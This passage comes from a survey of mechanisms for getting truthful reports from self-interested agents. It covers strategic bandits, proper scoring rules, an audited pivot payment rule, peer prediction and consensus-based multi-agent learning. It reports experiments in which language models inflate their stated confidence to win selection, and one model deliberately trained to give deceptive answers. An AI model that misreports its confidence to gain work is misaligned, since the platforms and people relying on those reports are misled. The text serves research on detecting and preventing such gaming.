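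*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where senders can withhold information but cannot lie. A small penalty for lying may achieve little. In the model of *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003), the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk as the penalty for misreporting shrinks. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) proves a similar result for senders who can destroy some of their own money to support a claim. In the deposit example, an average penalty of 1 unit for poor agents would change nothing, since they would still gain 2 by lying.

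### Choosing repeatedly

When a learner chooses among agents repeatedly, it can compare their claims with their results, and agents that misreport risk losing future work. The repeated confidence game, discussed in a later section, is one example. The standard model of repeated choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner selects one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward. It has to divide its rounds between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the one that has done best so far.

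An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a margin to each arm's average reward and selects the arm with the highest total. The margin is large for arms the learner has rarely tried and shrinks each time the arm is selected. When every arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, regret grows only in proportion to ln T. Other algorithms, such as EXP3, allow rewards to change in any way and guarantee a total reward that falls short of the best single arm's by at most order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

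In the strategic version, each arm is a self-interested agent. What it can gain by misreporting depends on whether it wants to keep rewards or only to be selected.

### Agents that keep part of the reward

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, by Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), studies arms that act like contractors. The selected arm receives a private reward v between 0 and 1, passes x to the learner and keeps v − x. The learner observes x but never v, so later outcomes don't reveal whether an arm kept too much.

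Suppose arm 1 always produces 1 and arm 2 always produces 0.8. If they compete, arm 1 can pass on slightly more than 0.8, win almost every round and keep about 0.2 each time. If they collude and pass on nothing, a learner that uses EXP3 will select them about equally often, so both earn more, with arm 1 averaging 0.5 per round and arm 2 averaging 0.4. The learner's regret, measured by the amounts passed on, is zero because neither arm passed on anything.

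The arms need some way to deter each other from breaking the arrangement. If they can see what others pass on to the learner, each can pass on nothing until a rival passes something on, then pass on its full reward in every later round. A low-regret learner will favour the arm that passes on more, so an arm that breaks the arrangement gains at most the learner's regret bound plus 1.

Arms can collude even when they see only which arm the learner selects. An arm that has fallen behind offers a tiny amount to attract the learner, while the arm ahead offers nothing, so their shares of the selections stay balanced. If the gap grows too large, the arm that is behind starts passing on its full reward. When the learner's regret bound is of order √T, two colluding arms can hold its total income to about T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so its average income per round falls towards zero as T grows.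 With K > 2 arms, the proof requires the best arm's lead over the second-best to be at most 1/K of the best arm's average reward. These results prove that a bad equilibrium exists, but Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria in which the learner does well.

Their solution resembles a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid:

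1. The learner selects each arm once and treats the amount w that it passes on as a report of its average reward.
2. It tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest report was, and selects that arm for most of the remaining rounds.
3. The arm must pass on exactly the second-highest amount each time. The learner drops it after any other payment, but if it always complies, it receives a bonus round and keeps the whole reward.
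4. The learner selects each of the other arms once more. Finally, it gives every arm about u + log w further rounds in which the arm can keep everything, where u is a constant large enough to make this number positive.

The last step gives each arm a reason to report its average reward honestly. If that average is μ, reporting w reduces the arm's payoff by w in the first round and adds μ log w in later rounds. The net gain, μ log w − w, is greatest when w = μ.

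If every arm follows its best strategy, the learner receives at least μ′T − o(T), where μ′ is the second-highest average reward and o(T) becomes negligible compared with T as T grows. In the example, this is about 0.8 per round. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a mechanism gives each arm a strategy that is best whatever the other arms do, it cannot guarantee the learner any fixed share of the gap between the highest and second-highest average rewards. Intuitively, the best arm only has to outbid its nearest rival. A modified mechanism also works when some arms always pass on their full reward and the learner doesn't know which ones they are.

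The guarantee assumes that reward distributions are fixed and that arms know their own average rewards, although giving them time to learn these averages would weaken the guarantee by only about T^(2/3). The learner also needs a lower bound on the arms' nonzero average rewards to set u. An arm may sometimes have to pass on more than it has just received, because the required payment stays fixed while its reward varies. All the learning happens at the start, so the mechanism fails if the arms' quality changes later.

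### Agents that can hide success but not invent it

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies arms that may report any amount between zero and their actual reward and keep the rest. The learner sees only the report. If each task either succeeds or fails, an arm can report a success as a failure but not the reverse, just as an online shop might conceal a sale from an advertiser but could not fabricate one.

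This restriction does not prevent collusion, since Braverman and colleagues prove their negative results under it. It also raises their mechanism's regret to order T^(2/3). Because the testing phase has a fixed length, an arm can keep rewards throughout it without losing any rounds, so the bonus for honesty has to outweigh everything the arm could gain by doing so.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a testing phase that ends sooner for arms with low reports:

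1. The learner selects the remaining arms in rotation. After each full cycle, it puts a margin of √(2 log T / n) on both sides of each arm's average report, where n is the number of times it has selected that arm. It drops any arm whose range lies entirely below the leader's.
2. Once a single arm remains, the learner selects it for the rest of the game. It stops if that arm's new average falls below the runner-up's and also falls short of its own earlier average by more than a similar margin.
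3. At the end, the learner pays bonuses. The winner recovers roughly the amount by which its reports exceeded the runner-up's, provided it did not trigger the stopping rule. Each eliminated arm receives more the closer its average came to the leader's.

An arm that hides rewards lowers its own average and risks earlier elimination, so a smaller bonus is enough to make honesty its best strategy, whatever the other arms do. With bonuses deducted from the learner's earnings, its regret relative to the second-best arm is at most of order √(KT log T). The regret is of order log(T)/Δ when clear gaps, represented by Δ, separate the top two arms from each other and from the rest. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the improvement could be large, though constants and logarithms also matter.

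The proof assumes independent rewards from fixed distributions and a learner that can make payments and end the game early. Even with honest reports, the learner cannot keep everything the best arm produces, because the bonus gives the winner the difference between what the best and second-best arms produce.

### Agents that misdescribe themselves

A router can often check the work of the agent it selected, which puts it in a stronger position. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), models such a learner. In each round, every arm reports a list of numerical features that describe, for instance, how relevant it is to the current user. An arm can report any features it likes, but its expected reward is a weighted sum of its true features. The learner observes the reward, with random noise, after selecting the arm. Each arm tries to be selected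 as often as possible.

Suppose a good agent and a poor one, with success rates of 90% and 40%, both report features that imply 90%. A greedy algorithm, which selects the agent with the best reported features, divides the tasks between them at random and averages 0.25 fewer successes per task than if it always chose the good agent. LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses features, also learns from rewards, but it uses them only to estimate how much each feature matters, not to check whether a particular agent performs as its reported features imply. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium under either algorithm, all the agents report whatever features maximise their immediate chance of selection. The learner in effect chooses at random, and its regret grows in proportion to T unless random choice would already do well.

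The remedy is based on the grim trigger, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates until the other side defects and never again. When the learner knows the feature weights and rewards contain no noise, it can permanently drop an arm the first time the arm's reward differs from what the arm promised. In the last K + 1 rounds, the learner selects at random among the remaining arms. One exaggeration can gain an arm at most one extra selection, but an honest arm can expect at least (K + 1)/K selections in those final rounds. Without the final rounds, an arm would lose nothing by lying near the end.

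With noisy rewards, one bad result doesn't prove dishonesty, so the learner compares totals. After selecting an arm n times, it drops the arm permanently if

total promised reward > total observed reward + 2√(n log T).

With T = 10,000, the margin is about 6.07√n. If an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and promises 90%, the difference between its promised and actual totals will exceed the margin after about 148 tasks. With an exaggeration of ten percentage points, this would take about 3,685 tasks, and with five points the difference would normally stay within the margin for all 10,000. The learner drops an honest arm with a probability of at most 1/T².

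Under this rule, an arm that lies while the others are honest can gain only about √T selections, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret is at most 1/T if every arm is honest, and at most of order K²√(KT log T) in any equilibrium.

When the learner doesn't know the weights, it could try to estimate them, but arms can distort the estimates by misreporting. The *optimistic* version of the mechanism therefore proceeds differently:

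1. It keeps a separate estimate of the weights for each arm, based only on that arm's reports and rewards.
2. It calculates a high and a low prediction of the reward that each arm's reported features promise, and selects the remaining arm with the highest optimistic prediction.
3. It adds up the low predictions from every round in which it selected that arm. If their total exceeds the total observed reward by more than the margin, it drops the arm.
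4. If no arms remain, it selects nothing and receives nothing for the rest of the game.

Keeping a separate estimate for each arm stops one arm from getting another eliminated. The learner must also leave its old predictions unchanged, because refitting them to the observed rewards would hide the discrepancy between the two. The learner may never discover the true weights. An arm can keep misstating its features as long as its rewards match the resulting predictions, but this does the learner little harm.

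With d features, K arms and T rounds, regret is at most of order d√(KT) when the arms are honest and dK²√(KT) in every equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second bound is very loose. With five arms, five features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 28,000 ignoring constants, although the learner could lose at most 10,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the factor K² is unnecessary.

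Their simulations used these same numbers of arms, features and rounds, and are more informative at this scale. The arms adjusted their features over 20 such periods to be selected more often. LinUCB performed better than the optimistic mechanism while the arms were truthful, but by the end it was almost as bad as random choice. The mechanism's regret stayed roughly constant. These results, averaged over ten runs, support the theory, though the arms used only one method of adapting and did not necessarily reach an equilibrium.

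Both noisy versions require a constant gap between the best arm and the others in each round. They also assume that no arm makes itself look worse than it is. This second assumption matters because an arm that under-reports in some rounds can over-report in others without being eliminated. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an arm whose true expected reward alternates between 0 and 1, alongside another that always offers 0.25. If the first arm reports 0.5 every time, its reports match its rewards on average, so the learner never eliminates it. The learner selects it in every round and earns 0.5 on average, whereas switching between the arms would have earned 0.625. If each reward is either a success or a failure, a learner that knows nothing else about the rounds cannot distinguish this arm from an honest one that has a 50% chance of success in every round.

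### When manipulation has a budget

Ordinary bandit algorithms do much better in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, by Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019). The arms also want to be selected, but here they alter their own reward signals. Arm i can change its signal by at most Bᵢ in total over all rounds. For example, a restaurant that wants more recommendations can afford only a limited number of discounts to improve its customers' ratings. The learner sees the altered rewards, but its regret is calculated from the true rewards.

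Feng and colleagues analyse three common algorithms: UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. ε-greedy usually selects the arm with the highest average but occasionally picks one at random. Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm from its posterior distribution and selects the arm with the highest draw. All three algorithms have regret of order max{B, K ln T} however the arms spend their budgets, where B is the combined budget of all arms except the best one. Regret per round therefore approaches zero if B grows more slowly than T.

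Repeated selection dilutes a fixed amount of manipulation. After n selections, a budget of Bᵢ has raised an arm's average by at most Bᵢ/n. An arm whose true average is Δ below the best can therefore keep its apparent lead for only about Bᵢ/Δ rounds. The learner loses Δ in each of these rounds, so its total loss is about Bᵢ. For example, an agent with a 40% success rate and a manipulation budget of 50, competing against an agent with a 90% success rate, could win about 100 extra tasks, and the learner would lose about 50 successes.

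Under UCB, an arm's best strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner selects it, whatever the other arms do. If rewards have an upper limit, the arm should raise each reward to that limit until the budget runs out. Feng and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is of the same order as their upper bound. They also ran 100 simulations of 10,000 rounds each, using three arms with average rewards of 5, 8 and 10. Regret rose roughly in proportion to the budget for all three algorithms and was lowest for Thompson sampling.

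The four models make different assumptions about what agents want and what they can falsify:

| Model | What an arm wants | What it can misstate | What the learner sees after selecting it | Benchmark and bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Reward it can keep | The reward it received | The amount passed on | Second-best arm; o(T) |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Reward it can keep, plus bonuses | Its reward, downwards only | The reported amount | Second-best arm; order √(KT log T) |
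| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Selections | Its features, without a budget | The true reward, with noise | Best arm in each round; order dK²√(KT), apart from logarithms |
| Feng and colleagues | Selections | Its reward, within a budget | The altered reward | Best arm; order max{B, K ln T} |

These results are consistent. When the arms worth 1 and 0.8 collude, they are selected about equally often and withhold all their reward, which totals about 0.9T. Manipulation on that scale would also allow regret proportional to T in the model with a budget. The best arm's motive also differs, because an arm that keeps what it withholds has a reason to lower its own reward, while an arm that wants only selections does not. The arms that misreport features have no budget, since they lose nothing in any round by giving a false description.

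Feng and colleagues' result also holds only if no one else can lower the best arm's reward. They cite earlier work in which an outside attacker who could lower that reward needed a budget of order ln T to make the regret of UCB and ε-greedy grow in proportion to T. Once a few bad results make the learner stop trying the best arm, the mistake can persist, as it did with agent C in the first section.

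When agents report their own results, the protection depends on how much an agent loses with each false report. If it loses nothing, the poor agent competing against the 90% agent can indefinitely inflate its average reported result by slightly more than 0.5. A UCB algorithm that learns from those reports will then give it most of the work.

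## Scoring and payment rules for honest confidence reports

A deposit can separate good agents from poor ones, but a learner often needs a probability, for instance to decide whether a patch is worth testing. A proper scoring rule scores probability reports so that an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

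### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, compares the reported probability r with the outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the version where higher is better,

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)².

An agent that believes it has a probability q of success expects a score of

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

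Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when r = q. An agent that believes its chance is 60% expects 0.76 if it reports 60% and 0.67 if it reports 90%.

Without the square, the score would be 1 − |r − y|, and the same agent would expect 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%, so it would always claim certainty. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, and an agent that reports 100% and fails scores minus infinity.

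A proper score gives an agent a reason to report what it believes, but the belief may still be wrong. If agent B in the first section sincerely believes that it succeeds 95% of the time, it will report 95%. Its average score will be about 0.55, compared with 0.75 if it knew its true rate of 50%, so it still has a reason to learn its true rate.

### How selection defeats the score

The calculation changes when the report also decides who gets the work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a platform that selects the K agents with the highest reported confidence. Suppose that selection is worth b to an agent and that the Brier score counts towards its payoff with weight η. An agent just below the cutoff can report q + d instead of q, gain b and lose ηd² in expected score. Inflation therefore pays whenever

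b > ηd².

With η = 1, a selection benefit of 0.05 and d = 0.1, the agent gains 0.05 and loses 0.01.

Whatever finite weight η the platform gives the score, some agents may be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying. With η = 5, the same agent would only break even by inflating its report, but an agent 0.01 below the cutoff would still profit unless η were at least 500. An agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as the exaggeration gets smaller.

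### The audited pivot mechanism

Zhou and colleagues' preprint proposes a payment rule that makes honesty the best report even at the cutoff. Every agent first produces a candidate piece of work and then reports its confidence in it. Each place on offer has a public value x, and the platform fills the places so that the sum of value times reported confidence is as large as possible. An agent receives its selection benefit G plus a transfer

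T = −G − p + (z/ε)[xy + ηS(r, y)].

Here p is a charge for displacing other agents, ε is the probability of an audit, and z is 1 if the platform audits this agent's work and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there is one place with x = 1, and selection is again worth 0.05. An agent believes that its work has a 60% chance of being right, and its only rival reports 65%. The agent could win the place by reporting 70%. Each term changes what it would gain by doing so:

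1. **−G** cancels the selection benefit. The agent gains 0.05 from being chosen and pays 0.05 back.
2. **−p** is the pivot charge. The platform works out the highest total the other agents could have reached without this agent and subtracts the total they reach with it. Here the charge is 0.65, because the rival would otherwise have had the place. An agent that displaces nobody pays nothing.
3. **xy** pays the agent for a correct result, in proportion to the value of its place. The agent expects 0.60 from this term.
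4. **ηS(r, y)** is the Brier score. With η = 1, the exaggeration costs 0.01.

The agent now loses 0.06 by lying, whereas with the score alone it gained 0.04. It also has no reason to understate its confidence. If it really believed its chance was 70%, it would expect to earn 0.70 for the result and pay 0.65 for the place.

When there are several places, an agent's pivot charge covers everyone who would have moved up without it. Suppose three agents report 90%, 80% and 50%, and the two places are worth 1 and 0.63. Without the first agent, the second would move up to the top place and gain 0.37, and the third would take the second place and gain 0.63. The first agent therefore pays 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.61.

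The factor z/ε allows the platform to check only some of the work. The platform sets the audit probability before it sees any reports, then chooses work to audit at random from both selected and rejected candidates. Dividing by ε keeps the expected payment the same as if all the work were checked. Because rejected work can also be audited, an agent that underrates itself, like agent C in the first section, would still produce evidence of its ability. This requires every agent to do the work before the platform chooses among them.

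### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent's true belief q is the only report that maximises its expected payoff, whatever the other agents report. With the Brier score, any other report r lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least η(r − q)².

The proof works by matching the agent's interests to the platform's. Once the selection benefit cancels out, the agent's expected payoff is the value of its own place times q, plus the reported value of everyone else's places, minus an amount its report cannot change, plus its expected score. If the agent reports q, the platform's selection rule maximises the sum of the first two terms. Any other report can at best produce an equally good allocation, and it lowers the expected score.

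The theorem assumes that the work is fixed before the agent reports, that the total value of the places is the sum of their individual values, and that audits are independent of both reports and outcomes. It also assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and care only about the current round. It therefore does not cover an agent that inflates its confidence now to secure work later.

The platform must also know exactly how much selection is worth to each agent. If it underestimates that benefit by any amount, an agent close enough to the cutoff can again profit from inflating its reported confidence. For example, a client could notice the selected agent and hire it elsewhere, and the platform might never learn of that benefit.

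Collusion is another gap, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the winner honestly reports 70% and the rival believes its own chance is 65%. By reporting 15% instead, the rival lowers the winner's charge by 0.50 and its own expected score by only 0.25, so the two agents could share the difference.

### The cost of rare audits

With a 5% audit rate, the platform multiplies each audited payment by 20. An agent owed one unit per round receives 20 units in about one round out of 20 and nothing in the others. Its average income is the same as if the platform audited everything, but the standard deviation rises from zero to about 4.4 units per round.

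Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by holding reports fixed and redrawing the audits. Reducing the audit rate from 100% to 10% multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 in one task and 30.1 in the other. Both factors exceed ten because payments varied relatively little under full auditing. At the 10% rate, the platform audited none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds. At a 5% rate, about 74% of rounds would have no audits.

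When audits are rare, the payment rule also relies more on the assumption that agents are indifferent to risk. An agent that prefers a steady income might choose a report that makes its payments vary less, even if that lowers its average payment.

### Language models under selection pressure

The experiments used six agents, two each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the main task, taken from AgentWebBench, the agents proposed documents for 200 web-search queries, and the platform selected two agents per query. Zhou and colleagues kept each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final confidence report under different payoffs.

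When selection was the only payoff, reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request to report again (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the agents that had started below the cutoff, 95.8% crossed it. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The neutral request also moved reports by an average of 0.185, up or down, so a model's initial confidence was a rather unstable measure of its belief. Because the comparison with the neutral request allows for this instability, the increase under selection is good evidence that these models respond to the payoff.

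The models had a strong incentive to inflate their reported confidence. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so any exaggeration of less than a full point would increase a model's payment if it got the model selected. The models that stayed below the cutoff under the Brier score therefore gave up money, perhaps because they didn't work out the payoffs.

A second test gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report without marking the best one. It compared the uncompensated Brier score, the audited pivot mechanism and compensated proper scoring. Compensated proper scoring cancels the selection benefit and adds the score, but has no pivot charge or payment for results. Zhou and colleagues credit this simpler rule to Craig Boutilier, who proved in 2011 that it is enough to make an honest report the best one. In the example with one place, lying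 would reduce the expected payoff by 0.01 under this rule, instead of 0.06.

| Measure, with the payoff tool | Brier score alone | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents crossing the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as under initial confidence | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
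| Reports with the highest available payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Average squared error against outcomes | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both compensated rules removed nearly all the inflation. Compensated scoring kept reports closer to the models' initial confidence and more often led to the same selection. The pivot mechanism had fewer crossings and a slightly lower squared error. The initial reports had an error of 0.414, and the models could reduce it only by departing from those reports, so the lower error does not indicate greater honesty. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated rule on models without the tool, so it is unclear whether a model would respond as well to a written description of the payments.

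Under the uncompensated score, crossings were more common with the tool than without it. The two tests offered the models different sets of reports, so they aren't directly comparable, but a higher rate with the tool makes sense because a model that can calculate its payoffs can also work out when lying would increase them.

Honest reports were often poor predictions. An agent that always answered 50% would have a squared error of 0.25. DeepSeek's initial reports did better, at 0.138, but those of the two Qwen models averaged 0.528 and 0.575. When the agents revised their beliefs together in a procedure called collaborative calibration, the group's error fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. A platform with two places to fill has to identify the best agents for each query, and more accurate probabilities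 did not make that possible.

### What the pivot charge adds

To compare the rules without relying on a model's arithmetic, Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the report that maximised each agent's expected payoff. On the search task, the selection under the uncompensated Brier score never matched the one that the agents' true beliefs would have produced. Under the pivot mechanism, it matched in 99.2% of cases.

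A second task used 50 faults in PostgreSQL databases. Six specialist agents ran diagnostic queries and exchanged findings over two rounds, and the platform passed two of them on for further attention. The pivot mechanism raised the benchmark's measure of success from 62.7% under the uncompensated score to 90.7%. These results confirm that the payments work as intended when agents optimise them, but they are not evidence about how language models behave.

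Compensated scoring did as well as the pivot mechanism whenever the program calculated payoffs exactly and could choose the agent's true belief. The two rules differed only when Zhou and colleagues introduced errors. When the calculated payoffs had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, agents changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. Under compensated scoring, an agent that is a distance δ below the cutoff loses about ηδ² by crossing it, which is tiny when δ is small. The pivot mechanism adds a loss proportional to δ.

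A platform could get a similar effect from compensated scoring by raising the weight of the score to about 8, but this would multiply the variance that audits add to the score payments by 64. The pivot mechanism also did better when the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, reproducing the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for compensated scoring. Both rates are low, which is a problem for a platform that can only guess the value of selection.

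### Scoring agents against one another

All these payments require someone to check at least some outcomes. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead scores an agent's report by how well it predicts what other agents report. The original method uses each report to update the predicted probability of another agent's report, then grades that prediction with a proper scoring rule. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) notes two weaknesses: the designer has to know how the agents' observations are related, and agents can coordinate on false reports. Reputation penalties based on complaints, discussed in a later section, are another substitute for direct checks.

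Peer prediction also works only if the agents have information about the same thing. It can score the reports of two reviewers who have both read a patch, but not an agent's confidence in work that nobody else has seen.

The simplest version, output agreement, pays each agent 1 if its report matches a peer's and 0 otherwise. Suppose two reviewers assess the same patches. For 40% of patches both think the patch works, for 30% both think it fails, and for the remaining 30% they disagree, half the time in each direction. A reviewer who thinks a patch works expects an honest peer to agree with probability 0.4/0.55, or 73%. One who thinks it fails expects agreement with probability 0.3/0.45, or 67%. Each therefore does best by reporting honestly if the other does.

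But the reviewers could also say "works" every time without reading anything. Both would always get the full payment, so neither could gain by changing its report. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and under output agreement it pays more than honest reporting.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 that uses several tasks. The platform pays for agreement on the same task and subtracts a penalty if one agent's report on that task matches the other's report on a different task. The penalty cancels any agreement that would have occurred regardless of the work. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) generalises this to reports with more than two possible values and calls it the correlated agreement mechanism. For the two reviewers, the average payments are:

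| What both reviewers do | Output agreement | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Always report "works" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 0.70 | 0.195 |

Agents that agree blindly now earn nothing, but agents that systematically reverse their reports still earn as much as honest ones, because the payments depend only on how the reports match. To tell reversed reports from honest ones, the platform needs outside knowledge, such as whether working patches are more common than broken ones.

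### When observations are finer than reports

The reviewer calculation assumes that each reviewer sees either a good patch or a bad one. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study agents that observe quality on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low".

In their example, quality varies around zero and each agent observes it with independent noise. The designer asks agents to report "high" whenever they observe a value above 0.1. An agent that observes 0.11 expects its peer to have seen something closer to the average, and thinks there is only a 48% chance that the peer's observation exceeds 0.1. Under output agreement, it does better by reporting "low". As agents just above the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and agents just above that have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone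 reports "low" whatever they observe.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism resists this drift under certain conditions, but in many of the cases Frongillo and colleagues analyse, it has only one informative threshold, which depends on how observations are distributed. The platform can then get honest reports but cannot choose the standard that "high" refers to. Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting reports on a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, which the platform can then convert into a yes-or-no answer.

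Some evidence also suggests that these payments can make people less honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. The task took little effort, and participants learned the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium. They might report more honestly on a platform that explained this.

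### Reporters that learn

Identifying an equilibrium does little to explain how agents reach it. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) examines two agents that adjust their strategies over a sequence of tasks. Each agent observes 0 or 1 and can report it truthfully, report the opposite, always report 1 or always report 0.

Two agents can both use learning algorithms with low regret, meaning that they miss out on little payment, and still never settle on honest reporting. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that such a pair of algorithms exists for any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds. The agents can follow a prearranged sequence of reports that ignores their observations, and neither would have earned noticeably more by sticking to any one of the four strategies.

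Correlated agreement does work with a narrower family of learners, which choose strategies by the total payment each strategy would have earned so far. In this version, the penalty applies when an agent's report matches its peer's report from the previous round. An agent that always reports 1 gains when its peer switches to 1 and loses when the peer switches back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. Honesty and reversal always have opposite totals. Once both agents favour honesty, honesty's total tends to grow, which reinforces the choice. The same applies if both favour reversal. If one agent is honest and the other reverses, both tend to lose until one changes.

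According to the theorem, the agents end up either both honest or both reversing, with probability 1. It applies only when there are two possible observations and the agents' observations are positively correlated. The original proof contained an error, and the revised version adds a condition on how quickly a learner abandons strategies that have fallen behind. The simulations add little support because their observations did not meet the correlation requirement. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* cites more favourable evidence from replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. In that model, mechanisms that compare several tasks avoided uninformative equilibria.

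*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021; published at ICLR 2023) applies peer prediction to multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents see only part of their environment and exchange messages, which they may have reason to falsify. Training adds a reward for each message, equal to the log probability that the agents' shared policy, given that message, assigns to another agent's actual action. It then subtracts an average so that these extra rewards sum to zero across the group, which means honesty can change each agent's reward without changing the group's total.

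Ohsawa claims that training converges to the best possible outcome for the group if the extra reward has enough weight. The weight must exceed the largest rate at which an agent could trade the extra reward for reward from the game, so that honesty is always worth more than deception. A designer would struggle to confirm this beforehand. The proof also treats the training objective as strictly concave, which objectives for neural networks usually are not.

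The experiments covered seven hunting, traffic and StarCraft tasks with up to 20 communicating agents. With the network design unchanged, the extra reward improved the average result in every task. In the traffic task with 20 cars, the average cost fell from 216 to 133. But Ohsawa trained each system only three times, and in five tasks the improvement was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. The results are promising, but they don't establish the general convergence stated in the theorem.

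### Language models as peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions without using the correct answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The score of the participant whose answer the expert sees is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

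An answer that raises the probability of the other answer from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log 2.5, or about 0.92. The expert only has to know how the answers are related, not which one is right.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as Llama. The method also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

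In a separate evaluation, direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A small judge has to recognise a false answer unaided, while a small expert only has to find that the answer does not help it predict the other participants' answers.

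The theory behind these results is less secure than the experiments might suggest. If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic and prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts. For multiple-choice questions with four options, if the constants that measure variation in beliefs add up to 1, their bound requires about 720 of each to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

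Only one of those four participants was told to deceive, so honest answers had more support. That advantage could disappear if most of the group gave the same false answer, as with majority voting among observers. The theorems cover an agent that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs further research.

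## Simulations and proofs on false rewards among learning agents

Agents may also depend on one another's reports while they are still learning. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team tries to maximise its average reward, but each agent may see only its own reward. For example, delivery robots from several companies could try to improve the whole fleet's performance without any company disclosing its robots' rewards. The agents can exchange estimates of the team's reward instead of their individual rewards. These estimates are unchecked self-reports, so one uncooperative agent can change what the whole team learns.

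### Learning the team's reward by averaging

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) analyses an algorithm of this kind, based on one that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018. Every agent sees the state of the environment and all the agents' actions, but only its own reward. Each agent keeps a policy and two estimates with adjustable parameters. The first, with parameters λ, estimates the team's average reward for each state and action. The second, with parameters v, estimates each state's value, which is the total reward the team can expect from that state onwards.

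At each step, an agent does the following:

1. It compares its own reward with its estimates and moves λ and v slightly towards values that would have predicted that reward better.
2. It makes its latest action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. It judges the result by the estimated team reward, not by its own reward.
3. It sends its new λ and v to its neighbours in the communication network.
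4. It replaces its λ and v with a weighted average of its own parameters and those it has received.

The averaging lets every agent's reward influence the shared parameters; without it, each agent would learn only its own reward. The parameters that minimise the average squared error against the individual rewards also best fit the team's average reward, so the agents can learn that average without revealing their individual rewards.

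### One agent that never averages

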